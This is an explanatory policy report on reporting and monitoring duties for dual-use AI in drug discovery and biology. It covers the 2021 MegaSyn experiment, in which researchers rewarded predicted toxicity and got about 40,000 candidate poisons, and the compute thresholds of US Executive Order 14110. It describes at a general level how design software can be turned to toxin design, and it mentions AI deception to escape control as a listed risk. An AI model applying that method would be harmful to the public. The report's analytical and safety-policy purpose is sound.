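# Dual-use AI in pharmaceuticals and other sensitive sectors: how reporting and monitoring duties could be designed

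## What dual-use AI is, and what a duty to report it would involve

Dual-use AI is artificial intelligence that can be used both for legitimate purposes and to cause serious harm, above all by making weapons. Drug discovery is a common example. Pharmaceutical companies use AI models to propose new molecules, estimate which would be toxic to patients, and design proteins. Someone looking for a poison or a dangerous biological agent could use several of the same models, as one drug-discovery company found in 2021 when it tested its own software. Chemistry, biotechnology, nuclear technology and cyber security have the same problem in other forms.

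One proposed response, a duty to report, would require developers in these sectors to tell a public authority about the AI they build or use, much as chemical plants and nuclear facilities already account to inspectors for their materials. Whether this can work depends on how well a method for controlling materials applies to software, and on details such as which work must be reported and who reads the reports.

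### Two meanings of dual use

In export control, "dual-use" describes items that have both civil and military uses. The European Union's dual-use regulation includes software and technology among these items, according to the summary on EUR-Lex, the EU's law portal. *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (2026) traces the term to the US Office of Technology Assessment, which used it in the 1990s to stress that the technologies behind weapons of mass destruction also had peaceful purposes.

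Public-health bodies define dual use by distinguishing beneficial uses from harmful ones. The World Health Organization's *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* (2022) applies the term to knowledge, methods, products or technologies that come from peaceful research but that someone could turn to harmful ends. It uses a narrower term, "dual-use research of concern", for work that someone could easily misapply with little or no modification.

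The two meanings partly overlap. A ship's navigation system is dual-use in the first sense because a navy can use it. Even if no army wants a model that predicts toxicity, the model is dual-use in the second sense because one person could use it to poison someone. The second sense suits drug discovery better, but it is very broad, since much ordinary chemistry and biology could hurt someone. Even the civil-military definition is broad. SIPRI (2021), the Stockholm peace research institute, observed that the EU's controls cover many harmless transfers, including the software in self-driving cars.

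A workable rule therefore needs to be more exact than the label "dual-use". The EU regulation has an annex listing the items that need an export authorisation, and a catch-all provision that extends the requirement to unlisted items intended for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

### Why software fits the idea less well than materials

A trained AI model is harder to track than a drum of a chemical. The drum has an owner and a location, an inspector can measure it, a customs officer can stop it at a border, and a factory that sells it no longer has it. The model is a file of numbers that people can copy at almost no cost while keeping the original. The Centre for Future Generations' *Double-edged tech* contrasts data, algorithms and models, which people can share without effort, with the computing hardware behind them, which is physical and easier to trace.

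The law has also treated published software leniently. The Centre for Future Generations notes that the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement among 42 countries, and the EU regulation both cover some software but exclude whatever is "generally available to the public". The US Commerce Department exempts most software posted openly on the internet. The State Department, which has its own export rules, has no such exemption, and Moulange, Alexanian and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools*, found it unclear how the two sets of rules apply to AI tools for biology. Where published software is exempt, a developer can take a model outside the controls by releasing it to everyone, which also makes misuse hardest to prevent.

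Purpose is hard to infer from materials too. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an essay on arms control and AI, gives the example of a fermenter, which may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. An inspector can take a sample from a fermenter, but a model's file contains no record of what its users have asked it to do. That evidence is in the queries and results, which stay on the user's own computer if the user has downloaded the model.

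### The AI tools of drug discovery

To find a medicine, chemists search an enormous number of possible molecules for one that acts on the disease, does the patient little harm and is practical to make. AI now helps with all three.

Chemical design models propose new molecules or predict their properties. The predictive models are older. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes how chemists in the 1990s and 2000s began using statistical learning to link a molecule's measurable features to its chemical or biological activity. Toxicity predictors use the same method. Developers train them on compounds whose toxic effects laboratories have measured, and the models then estimate the toxicity of untested compounds. Companies use these estimates to discard dangerous candidates early. A model that does this has to capture what makes a molecule dangerous, so developers cannot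 simply leave out the hazardous capability and keep the safety function.

Other chemical design models generate candidate molecules. Typically, the generator proposes a batch, predictors score each molecule, and the program uses the scores to guide the next batch, over many rounds. The user chooses the scoring rule to reflect what they want.

Once researchers have a molecule worth making, a synthesis planner works backwards from it to ingredients that a chemist can obtain, and sets out the reactions in between. This step is important for oversight because a toxic molecule can't harm anyone until someone is able to make it.

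Biological AI models learn mainly from biological data, such as protein or DNA sequences. AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's shape from its sequence, and a public database now holds its predictions for more than 200 million proteins. Newer models generate new sequences. In *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) report that researchers used two genome models to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and that 16 of the designs were viable in the laboratory. No published study has done this for a new human pathogen. In *Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology*, Pannu (2025) warned a US House subcommittee that a model able to design a harmless virus for delivering gene therapy could also help to design one that escapes the immunity vaccines give.

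Language-model agents connect these tools. An agent is a language model, of the kind behind chatbots, that can plan a task, run other software, read the results and decide what to do next. ChemCrow, an early example, connected GPT-4 to specialist chemistry programs and a robotic platform, and used them to plan and carry out syntheses. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, says an agent can choose the right tool, prepare its inputs and interpret its output for the user. The brief also warns that an agent and a biological tool may together have capabilities that testing either alone would not reveal. A report about a single model could miss these capabilities too.

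Finally, cloud laboratories let customers order experiments over the internet, and automated equipment carries them out. Some automated laboratories are also self-driving, meaning the results of one round of experiments determine the next without human intervention. King traces the design to Eve, a robot for early-stage drug discovery.

How much this helps an untrained person is disputed, and the answer differs between computer and laboratory tasks. Chan and colleagues review a randomised study of 153 people in which access to language models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' success at laboratory tasks. In a 2026 study of computer-only tasks, novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The laboratory study tested models that are now more than a year old, so it is weak evidence of the limits of current ones. The gap is still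 a reason to look at the physical steps, such as buying DNA or booking a laboratory, which a duty on AI developers alone would not cover.

### The proposal, and why it might go by sector

Several groups have argued for parts of a reporting duty, mostly for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. In *Chemical & Biological Weapons and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), written for the non-profit Future of Life Institute, Chaudhry and Klein urged the US government to register large training runs and to add AI to its guidance on dual-use research. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) set out what developers could report about biological risks. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) called on Congress to appoint a coordinator to receive reports of dangerous capabilities and pass them to the agencies that need them.

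The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) came closer to proposing a duty based on sector. It suggested that Congress extend federal oversight of dual-use research to work done only on computers, and to private companies. A drug company's project would then fall under oversight because of its subject, whatever the size of the model. Later that year Pannu, a scholar at the same centre, asked Congress for a narrower version. Under it, the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would define the small class of biological models that pose a risk to society and work out how to test them. Frontier companies could already send that office their safety results, but no federal law required them to.

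Others would leave the task with companies and research institutions. WHO's *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026) encourages companies to follow good practice and work closely with regulators, but does not propose that they file reports. *Ten quick tips for mitigating dual-use risks* (Hattab, 2026) adapts a form of institutional review to biological AI. The steps are to identify the risk, weigh it against the benefit, and repeat the review as the work goes on.

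The main argument for setting rules by sector is that rules for frontier models use the wrong criteria. They tend to select models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. Moulange and colleagues calculated that training RoseTTAFold, a popular model for predicting protein structure, took eight graphics chips four weeks and cost about 10,000 US dollars. GPT-4, then the most capable language model, reportedly cost about 63 million dollars. Monitoring giant data centres would not detect a project as small as RoseTTAFold.

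The developers are also different, in that many work in universities and start-ups and often publish their models outright. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries. Of the tools that the surveyors examined closely and classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open-source.

These figures also weaken the case for the proposal. A duty on the pharmaceutical industry would cover a company that uses an open model, but not the university group abroad that released it. Moulange and colleagues expected that a regulator would struggle to track compliance among so many developers, that some work would move to countries with lighter rules, and that the burden would be heaviest for small teams. A sector-wide duty would also produce many reports about harmless AI, since Pannu judges that only a narrow set of advanced biological models currently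 warrants oversight.

An authority would probably learn most from reports on models that companies keep to themselves. Government testers can download an open model and examine it without anyone's report. They cannot do this with closed models, and NTI (2026), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, points out that limited access may prevent some misuse while leaving outsiders with less idea of what a model can do. A rule can therefore reasonably use the sector to decide whom to ask, but it needs a second, narrower test to decide what they must report.

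### Five kinds of duty

People use "reporting" loosely for several different obligations, which ask very different amounts of a developer.

Registration means telling an authority that something exists, usually once, at or before the start. Chaudhry and Klein's proposed register of large training runs is an example.

A declaration is a regular report of activities, due whether or not anything has gone wrong. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, proposed that companies report on certain advanced AI models and computing clusters. The filings would have been quarterly (Egan, Simon and colleagues, 2024, *US AI Industry Reporting for Duty*). The bureau's head, Alan Estevez, compared the plan to its long-running surveys of the defence industry. The reports were meant to inform the government, and companies would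 not have needed permission to go ahead.

An incident report is due only after a harmful or dangerous event. A draft US bill of 2026, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would require developers to report critical AI safety incidents to the Commerce Department, according to the news site PYMNTS. This kind of duty places little burden on developers until an incident occurs. Its weakness in dealing with weapons risks is that the first reportable event could be an attack.

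Monitoring is ongoing observation by an authority, a supplier or the developer. The Frontier Model Forum holds that AI developers can monitor how their own agents use biological tools, but cannot monitor all the tools in circulation. Developers would have to examine whole sequences of actions, such as running code and fetching data, because a single question and answer may show nothing unusual.

Licensing is the strictest option, because the activity may not proceed until an authority approves it. Under the EU's export regulation, a company must apply before shipping a listed item, state the destination, end-user and intended use, and keep detailed records for five years. A licence application contains much the same information as a report, but the authority can refuse it.

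### Six questions for any reporting regime

Chemical, nuclear, biological and AI regimes combine these duties in different ways. Six questions make them comparable.

1. Who reports? The developer is the obvious answer, but there are others. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* describes a US framework for screening synthetic DNA that puts the responsibility on suppliers and their customers, and not necessarily on the developers of design tools. Harvard's Belfer Center would go on to require reports when a customer fails a legitimacy check.

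2. What is the trigger, the fact that makes a report due? It may be a quantity, a capability, a kind of data or an incident. Triggers can go stale. Daley notes that as training becomes more efficient, a model below a computing threshold may reach the very capability that the threshold was meant to catch.

3. What is in the report? The examples in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* include the results of tests for dangerous biological capabilities and records of users who broke the rules. A thin report is of little use, while a very full one could itself help an attacker or a competitor who got hold of it.

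4. Who receives it? The same proposal would keep some details of development and deployment for governments alone, and share information about risks with other developers and independent experts.

5. How does anyone check it? Verification means establishing that a declaration is true and complete, for example by inspection. The access that inspectors need can expose trade or military secrets, and Daley expects companies and states to resist it for that reason.

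6. What follows? An authority may file the report, ask for more, inspect, or stop the work, and it needs both the legal power and the time to do so. If it learns of a forbidden training run only after someone has trained and copied the model, the regime, in Daley's words, "provides information, not a warning".

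## A drug-discovery company's test of its own software

In 2021, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, of Raleigh, North Carolina, tested its own software and found that it would propose poisons as readily as medicines. The experiment is a useful test for any reporting duty because the researchers meant well and knew their field, yet by their own account it had never occurred to them that anyone could misuse their work.

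### The invitation

Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss federal institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, holds a conference every two years on scientific developments that could affect the treaties against chemical and biological weapons. The laboratory invited the company to speak at the 2021 meeting about how someone could misuse drug-discovery AI.

*The Impacts of Artificial Intelligence on Chemical Security* (Ekins, 2024) reproduces the e-mail that started the work. On 27 August 2021, Sean Ekins, the company's owner and chief executive, asked his colleague Fabio Urbina for examples to show at the conference, a closed online meeting from 12 to 15 September. The e-mail shows that the experiment went from idea to talk in less than three weeks, although Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* dates the invitation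 to 2020.

Ekins suggested the nerve agent VX as the example. He had it in mind because the company was already modelling how the human body processes pesticides and nerve agents, in a project funded by the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency. Even with that project under way, it took an outsider to raise the subject of misuse.

### What the software produced

MegaSyn, the company's chemical design model, proposes molecules and scores them. It normally deducts points for predicted toxicity and adds points for a predicted effect on the disease. For the conference, the researchers rewarded predicted toxicity instead of penalizing it.

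In under six hours, the software generated about 40,000 molecules that scored within the researchers' chosen threshold. They included VX and other known chemical warfare agents. Many of the molecules were new, and the model predicted that some would be more toxic than VX. The software ran on a 2015 Mac, according to Scientific American, and Urbina told the magazine that the work "wasn't any different from something we had done before".

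The 40,000 figure that made headlines is a count of predictions, and a stricter threshold would have given a smaller number. The researchers did not make or test any of the molecules, or examine whether anyone could make them. The list included known warfare agents, which suggests that the scoring had some basis in reality, although finding VX is less surprising because the researchers had picked it as their example. The known agents give little idea of how many of the new molecules would be as toxic as predicted. Toxicity models are usually least reliable on compounds unlike those they were trained on, and many of the new molecules were of this kind.

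Urbina and Ekins wondered whether they had already crossed an ethical line, and decided not to narrow the list further. Paul Root Wolpe, a bioethicist at Emory University, agreed with their decision and thought they were obliged to stop once they could show that the threat was possible.

### Is making the substance the hard part?

Critics replied that a list of molecules is far from a weapon. Von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, agreed that the software was easy to turn to harmful use, and said almost anyone who designs drugs by computer already knew this. But he argued that no model could reliably predict whether a molecule could feasibly be made at an acceptable cost. A weapon also has to meet practical requirements that a toxicity score doesn't measure. He saw little reason for anyone to want a new nerve agent, since existing ones are lethal enough.

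Asimov Press' *AI Offers Poisons, People Make Decisions*, an essay by the cancer researcher Chris Bassil, compares poisons with medicines. Finding raw materials, keeping a compound stable and manufacturing it are difficult, which is partly why AI has not produced large numbers of miracle drugs. Bassil expected the same obstacles to hold back poisons, at least in the near term. The comparison is only partly fair, because many drug candidates fail by harming patients or not treating the disease, while someone who wants a poison does not have to make it safe or get it past a regulator.

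Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past programmes showed "time and again" that what looks possible in theory may not work in practice.

The company's researchers had conceded part of this in print, writing that causing serious harm still required some expertise in chemistry or toxicology. But they argued that the remaining steps were getting easier, because laboratories were becoming automated and many companies make molecules to order, under what the researchers considered poor regulation. Rosenzweig (2022), a former US homeland security official, agreed with them in *Artificial Intelligence and Chemical and Biological Weapons*. Rosenzweig accepted that synthesis is not trivial but pointed out that the drug industry does it every day, and saw no reason why a lethal molecule should be harder. That goes too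 far, because suppliers who have no cause to turn away a drug company may refuse a suspicious order, and the Chemical Weapons Convention controls many ingredients of the known agents.

Elana Fertig, a computational scientist at Johns Hopkins, took a position between the two sides, arguing that the software would not remove the practical difficulties but could speed up the work of someone able to deal with them.

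Evidence since then supports both sides. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Context on In Silico Research and Biosecurity* (2025), Lynda Stuart, who had co-chaired a study of AI in the life sciences, described computer designs as hypotheses that become a worry only when someone makes them. She said AI was helping most with design and much less with building and testing. She thought that designing toxins remained challenging and still took extensive experiments. Yet she called AI tools for designing molecules very powerful, because the task is fairly simple and the data are plentiful. Roger Brent of the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Center added that a design tool can be useful without being fully accurate, and that language models had become valuable in laboratory work as well as computer work.

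The studies of novices described earlier are consistent with this view, while ChemCrow's robotic syntheses are evidence against it. Stuart noted that more computational groups were adding their own laboratories, so it may become easier to go from designing a substance to making it, even for people who don't use robots.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, has since published *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by a working group of its scientific advisers. In a presentation on the report, OPCW (2026) lists "risks and indicators of misuse" among the topics in the group's terms of reference. Indicators matter for reporting because people must recognise misuse before they can report it, and MegaSyn's dangerous run looked like routine work to its own operators.

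If making the substance is the main obstacle, a report about design software gives an authority early but rather weak evidence of danger. The report would be more useful when combined with information from the companies that supply chemicals or carry out syntheses.

### How the paper came out, and who called

Urbina and Ekins wrote up the experiment with two specialists they had not worked with before the talk: Filippa Lentzos, a social scientist at King's College London, and Cédric Invernizzi, an arms-control expert at Spiez Laboratory. Their commentary appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2022.

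According to Ekins, in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, the authors censored their own text, Spiez Laboratory reviewed and approved it before submission, and the journal's editor and reviewers then cut it further. The process took five months. Even so, the journal accidentally released the article before telling the authors, and the workshop proceedings say it stayed openly available for a month.

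Any authority that collects reports on dangerous capabilities could make the same sort of mistake, and it would hold fuller descriptions than the journal printed. A leak would be hard to reverse. Steinn Sigurðsson, who helps run a large online archive of scientific papers, told the workshop that material is copied as soon as it goes online, and that taking it down can draw attention to it.

The public record of the case came from the press. The OECD's database of AI incidents and hazards includes an entry, *AI System Generates 40,000 Potential Chemical Weapons in Hours* (2022), based on news coverage from March 2022, six months after the conference.

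Governments got in touch soon after the article was published. Ekins says he heard from the White House in March 2022 and was then invited to speak in June to the Australia Group, an informal group of countries that coordinates export controls on chemical and biological materials. The OPCW invited him to a workshop in The Hague, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency asked for a presentation, and the FBI telephoned. Companies also approached him with business proposals.

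Ekins told the 2025 workshop that people had also contacted him wanting to use the technology for malicious purposes, including designing chemical weapons. He refused. He said he would probably not have published the work if he had foreseen the consequences.

### What the authors recommended

Most of the recommendations in the 2022 commentary were voluntary. It called on scientific societies to discuss the problem, universities to teach ethics to computing students as well as chemists, and companies to agree on a code of conduct modelled on The Hague Ethical Guidelines, a set of principles for chemists. It also suggested that developers offer models through an online interface instead of handing over the files, and said that Ekins's company would restrict any models it opened to outside users. An interface lets the developer decide who can use a model, and Ekins told Scientific American that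 it could also limit how many molecules a user generates and steer the results away from toxic ones.

The commentary includes one proposal for reporting, which von Csefalvay quotes in full. The authors thought that a "reporting structure or hotline to authorities" might be valuable after a lapse, or if they learned that anyone was developing toxic molecules for non-therapeutic uses. In the terms used earlier, this is a channel for incident reports, with no regular declarations. The authors did not say which authority would receive the reports, or whether a company would have to make them.

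The wording would also need revision before it could become a rule. Read literally, it covers makers of insecticides and weedkillers, who routinely develop toxic molecules for non-therapeutic uses. It would also have required the authors to report their own experiment.

Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues (2022) returned to the episode that July in *A teachable moment for dual-use*, and in 2023 the same four authors published ten recommendations. They repeated the calls for training and controlled access, and added that researchers should disclose in their papers how others might misuse the work. The tenth recommendation was to regulate software and its applications in industry and universities. In later slides, Ekins goes further than the hotline, calling for oversight of computer-only research with dual-use potential and for an assessment of benefits and risks before a project starts. He also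 worries that restrictions on AI could become part of a broader attack on science.

Von Csefalvay opposed both regulation and self-regulation. He argued that most people who use these tools have harmless aims, and that controls would slow them down without stopping a determined adversary who had scientists, a laboratory and a few hundred dollars of computing. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thought regulation could be premature until someone showed that the technology makes weapons easier to develop. Stuart said that withholding training data makes a model less useful to honest researchers, while a malicious user can retrain the model on other data.

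These objections are strongest against restrictions meant to deny everyone access to tools. A duty to report leaves the tools available, so it burdens honest researchers less, but it has to give the authority information it would not otherwise get.

### Whether a reporting duty would have caught the project

Most of the duties described earlier would have missed this test. A 2015 Mac is far below any training-compute threshold that legislators have considered. If chemical design models had to be registered, an authority would have known about MegaSyn, but only as one of many similar programs with an ordinary medical purpose. The danger arose when the researchers changed how they scored molecules, and developers don't update a register entry for that kind of change.

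Regular declarations would have been too slow. A company reporting every quarter, as the US Commerce Department proposed for advanced AI in 2024, would have filed its report after the conference ended. It might well have left out the experiment, since it took only a few hours of computing and was done for a talk.

Other duties apply when a developer judges its own work to be dangerous. Many rules on dual-use research depend on such a judgement, because only the researchers know the work well enough to make it. The company's account is strong evidence against relying on it. The account states that "the thought had never previously struck us", although the company had worked on Ebola and neurotoxins. Ekins told the 2025 workshop that he had never had training in dual use and had not assessed risks and benefits. Nobody above him could have asked him to do so: "I own my own company, so I am the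 oversight."

One company's recollection cannot show how common this is. It is compatible with von Csefalvay's remark that everyone in the field knew the software could work in reverse, though the two seem to conflict. A chemist can know that a score works in both directions and never think of it as a security matter. Asked on a form "Is your work dual-use?", that chemist would sincerely answer "no", despite being able to explain exactly how to misuse it.

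*When All Research Is Dual Use*, Sam Weiss Evans's spring 2022 essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*, uses the case to criticise US oversight more generally. Evans argues that federal policy concentrated on pathogens and on work that someone could directly misapply, so officials spent their effort on research they already knew to be worrying, while new threats are most likely to appear where nobody is looking. The company learned of one such threat only because a security conference happened to invite it.

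Evans wants funders, reviewers and teachers to make security part of research from the start, and explicitly does not conclude that companies should file more reports. His approach would have helped Ekins, who had no security training. But it depends on reaching every small firm in the field, and it gives the authorities no more information about what those firms can do.

The invitation suggests a better design. Spiez Laboratory asked the company how someone could misuse the technology, rather than whether its work was dangerous, and less than three weeks after Ekins first e-mailed Urbina for examples, the company had one to present. A reporting form could ask every developer in the sector the same question, or ask for facts, such as whether a model predicts lethal doses and whether users can change what it rewards. People can answer factual questions correctly without having thought about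 weapons. But a great many drug companies would answer yes, because they predict toxicity to protect patients, and the authority would have to work out which of them deserved a closer look.

If the company had reported the experiment, a Swiss authority would have learned little, because the Swiss government's own laboratory had requested the talk. Officials in Washington might have heard six months before the White House made contact. There was no planned attack for them to stop, but they could have warned other companies and advised on publication, perhaps in time to prevent the accidental release.

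The approaches Ekins received afterwards would have made more useful reports. A company can tell that a stranger's request for help designing a chemical weapon is suspicious without assessing its own research. Such requests are presumably too rare to overwhelm an authority, and each gives investigators a person to look into. The proposed hotline would have suited these reports well, but it would miss people who download an open model and run it at home, because they don't need to ask a company for help.

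## The United States rule on "dual-use foundation models"

The United States' only attempt to make developers report AI to the government under the label "dual-use" was Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. Under the order, the Commerce Department had to require reports from companies building "dual-use foundation models". A foundation model is a large model trained once on general data and then adapted to many tasks. The order lasted less than fifteen months. Before it ended, Commerce proposed a permanent version of the duty but left out the only reporting trigger aimed at biology.

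### The definition

The order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), sets five conditions, and a model must meet all of them to count as a "dual-use foundation model".

1. It is "trained on broad data". The order does not say how broad, but text from across the internet would qualify.
2. It "generally uses self-supervision". In self-supervised training, a model learns by predicting hidden parts of its data, such as the next word, so nobody has to label the examples.
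3. It has at least tens of billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.
4. It is useful "across a wide range of contexts".
5. It performs very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety, or someone could easily modify it to do so.

The order gives three examples of such tasks. A model might make it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It might automatically find and exploit software flaws in many targets, or use deception to escape human control. A model counts even if its developer has added safeguards against these uses.

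The phrase "easily modified" would fit MegaSyn, because its operators changed only its scoring. But the other conditions exclude software of that kind. A typical toxicity predictor learns from a narrow set of labelled data, has far fewer than tens of billions of parameters, and does one job. It therefore fails the first four conditions, however dangerous it is under the fifth. The definition can cover a chatbot that might help a poisoner, but not the specialist tools a chemist would use.

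### Two thresholds and their arithmetic

A developer cannot easily tell in advance whether a model will meet the fifth condition, so the order added a numerical test. It required Commerce to define technical conditions for reporting and keep them up to date. Until Commerce did so, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower.

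The lower threshold does not fit the definition. A model trained on DNA sequences has narrow training data and few uses outside biology, so it would seem to fail the first and fourth conditions. Read literally, the thresholds decided who had to report, and the definition only explained what the government was worried about.

Developers can estimate training compute before they begin. For the kind of neural network behind most language models, a common rule of thumb is:

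operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a small unit of data, such as part of a word or one letter of a protein sequence. To make its prediction for each token, the model performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or two operations. Calculating how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations per parameter. The counting convention matters near a threshold, and Commerce's later proposal specified that a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations.

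Training a hypothetical biological AI model with 100 billion parameters on one trillion tokens would take 6 × 10^11 × 10^12, or 6 × 10^23, operations. This is six times the biological threshold and less than a hundredth of the general one. The table compares this model with three other hypothetical models.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Threshold crossed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
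| Small chemical design model | 10 million | 1 billion | 6 × 10^16 | None |
| Large chemical design model | 1 billion | 100 billion | 6 × 10^20 | None |
| Biological AI model | 100 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^23 | Biological |
| General-purpose model | 1 trillion | 17 trillion | about 10^26 | General |

The small chemical model would need more than a billion times as much computing to reach the general threshold. The biological threshold would not apply to it at any size, because descriptions of small molecules are not biological sequences.

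A widely used tool can fall far below the biological threshold. RoseTTAFold, the protein-structure model mentioned earlier, was trained on eight chips for four weeks. If each chip had performed 10^14 operations a second throughout, the total would have been about 2 × 10^21 operations, one-fiftieth of the threshold.

### What a count of operations misses

Compute has advantages as a trigger for reporting. A company knows roughly how much it will use because it has to pay for it, and it can report a large training run before the run starts. The developer also doesn't have to assess danger, so the trigger would work even for someone who, like Ekins, had never thought about misuse.

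The weakness of the threshold is that the number of operations measures a project's size and only loosely its risk. A developer who wanted to stay below the biological threshold could train a model with 50 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens, which takes 9 × 10^22 operations. That model would probably not be harmless if a slightly larger one deserved a report. Daley's point about efficiency also implies that later developers could get the same capability from a smaller training run.

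The word "primarily" creates another gap. Suppose a company trains a general model with 10^25 operations and uses a quarter of them on DNA and protein sequences. That is 2.5 × 10^24 operations on biological data, 25 times the biological threshold. The company still does not have to report the model, because most of the training data is not biological and the total is under 10^26 operations.

Both thresholds also count the computing used to train a model but not to run it, so they would not have covered the 2021 test. Nor would they cover most adaptations of existing models, which take little computing. Commerce's proposal counted such fine-tuning as training, but it applied only to a single "training run" above the threshold, whereas the order referred to the computing used to train a model. Someone who downloaded a large model and retrained it on hazardous data would probably never have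 reached the threshold.

The order gave regulators a separate source of evidence for checking developers' figures by requiring anyone who acquired or owned a very large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power. The threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second. A cluster of that size, running at full speed, would take about 12 days to reach 10^26 operations, so an official could compare reported clusters with reported models. The comparison fails for biological models, which had a reporting threshold of 10^23 operations. The same cluster would pass that threshold in 17 minutes, and one a thousand times smaller, which nobody had to report, would reach it in 12 days.

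The order also planned to get information from cloud companies. It told Commerce to propose rules requiring US providers to report any foreign customer who trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks, and to make their foreign resellers do the same. The report would identify the customer and the training run. This monitoring by suppliers could reveal developers who would never report themselves. But the provisional trigger was again 10^26 operations, with no lower figure for biology, so a foreign customer could have trained the biological model in the table on an American cloud without the provider having to report it under this rule.

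### A power borrowed from defence surveys

Congress had passed no law requiring AI developers to report, so the order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president make sure American industry can supply the country's defence. The act allows the government to demand information, reports and records from any person, inspect books and premises, and take sworn testimony, as far as needed to administer the act. Under the act, this power covers studies of what the defence industry can do. Presidents had delegated it to the Commerce Department, whose Bureau of Industry and Security used it to survey industrial sectors. The order relied on a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, for the reports from cloud companies.

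Because of this legal basis, Commerce had to present AI safety as a matter of military supply. In its proposal (Federal Register, 2024), it argued that makers of aircraft, tanks and missile launchers were adopting AI, and that the government needed to know which models existed and whether they were reliable and secure. It addressed misuse last, arguing that the government also had to prepare the defence industry for the possibility that foreign adversaries or non-state groups would use these models to develop weapons, and so needed to know what dangerous capabilities developers had found.

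This reasoning is plausible for a general-purpose model that an arms manufacturer might buy, but less so for a start-up's model that predicts whether a heart drug will harm the liver. The act's definition of national defence includes homeland security and stockpiling, which might cover some medicines and antidotes. Still, a duty aimed at drug discovery would be legally safer under its own statute.

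### How the proposed reports would have worked

Commerce first used the power on 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline, by sending a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. The proposed rule of 11 September 2024 would have turned this single survey into a regular declaration.

A company would first have had to notify the bureau by e-mail if it was conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations or acquiring a large cluster, or planned to do either within six months. Notices would have been due on 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January. The 15 April notice, for example, would have covered everything planned until 15 October.

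The bureau would then send questions, which the company had to answer within 30 days. The company had 14 days to correct incomplete answers and seven days to reply to requests for clarification. Once it had nothing more to report, it had to confirm this every quarter for seven quarters.

The questions had to cover four topics:

- activities to train or develop the models, and the protection of that work against sophisticated attackers;
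- who owned and held the model weights (the finished parameters), and how they protected them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave or reveal dangerous abilities, and what the company had done in response;
- anything else relevant to the models' safety and reliability, or to national security.

The third topic is the most relevant to poisons and pathogens. Until the government issued guidance on testing, the order required companies to describe any tests they had run on whether a model made biological weapons easier to develop, acquire or use, along with tests of hacking, of influencing events and of self-replication. This list omitted chemical weapons, although the order's definition included them.

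The duty applied to US citizens and permanent residents, to organisations formed under US law and to anyone located in the country. The term "company" included universities and research centres. Foreign groups that publish models from abroad would have been outside the rule.

The rule would have applied to very few companies. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models or clusters, all of them well-resourced technology firms. It wrote that the threshold for models was above "all or virtually all models in use". It estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year, or about 333 hours per company if divided among 15.

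The proposal dropped the biological threshold. Its legal text contains only the general threshold of 10^26 operations and the threshold for clusters. In the introduction, the bureau wrote that it would cover models trained mainly on biological sequences, at the lower threshold of 10^23, in "a separate survey", but it gave no date or reason. A company training the biological model in the table would therefore not have had to report anything about it under the new rule.

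The split may have had a practical reason. The US government already knows most of the companies that build large language models, but it would first have to find many of the developers of biological models and write different questions for them. Still, the split postponed the part of the order most relevant to drug discovery.

### The case for the rule, and its weaknesses

The Bureau of Industry and Security defended the proposal as a way to learn whether models could withstand cyberattacks and had only a limited risk of misuse. It argued that the rule would protect security while continuing to "foster innovation". The strongest argument for the rule was that it required companies to give notice of plans up to six months ahead, whereas under most of the duties considered earlier an authority learns of work only after it has happened. Large training runs need months of preparation, so a company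 would usually have plans to declare in time.

However, the advance notice gave officials no power to intervene. The proposal did not require a company to wait for the bureau's questions before starting a training run, or to stop if its answers were alarming. A 12-day run that began just after a notice could end before the answers were due.

The bureau gave the public 30 days to comment and asked especially about how often companies should report, how it should collect and store the information, and where to set the thresholds.

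The objection to quarterly notices is that they are a burden when nothing has changed and too slow for reporting changes. The bureau addressed the burden by letting companies file a one-line confirmation that nothing had changed. It did not address the delay, because the rule contained no separate duty to report an accident or a newly discovered capability immediately.

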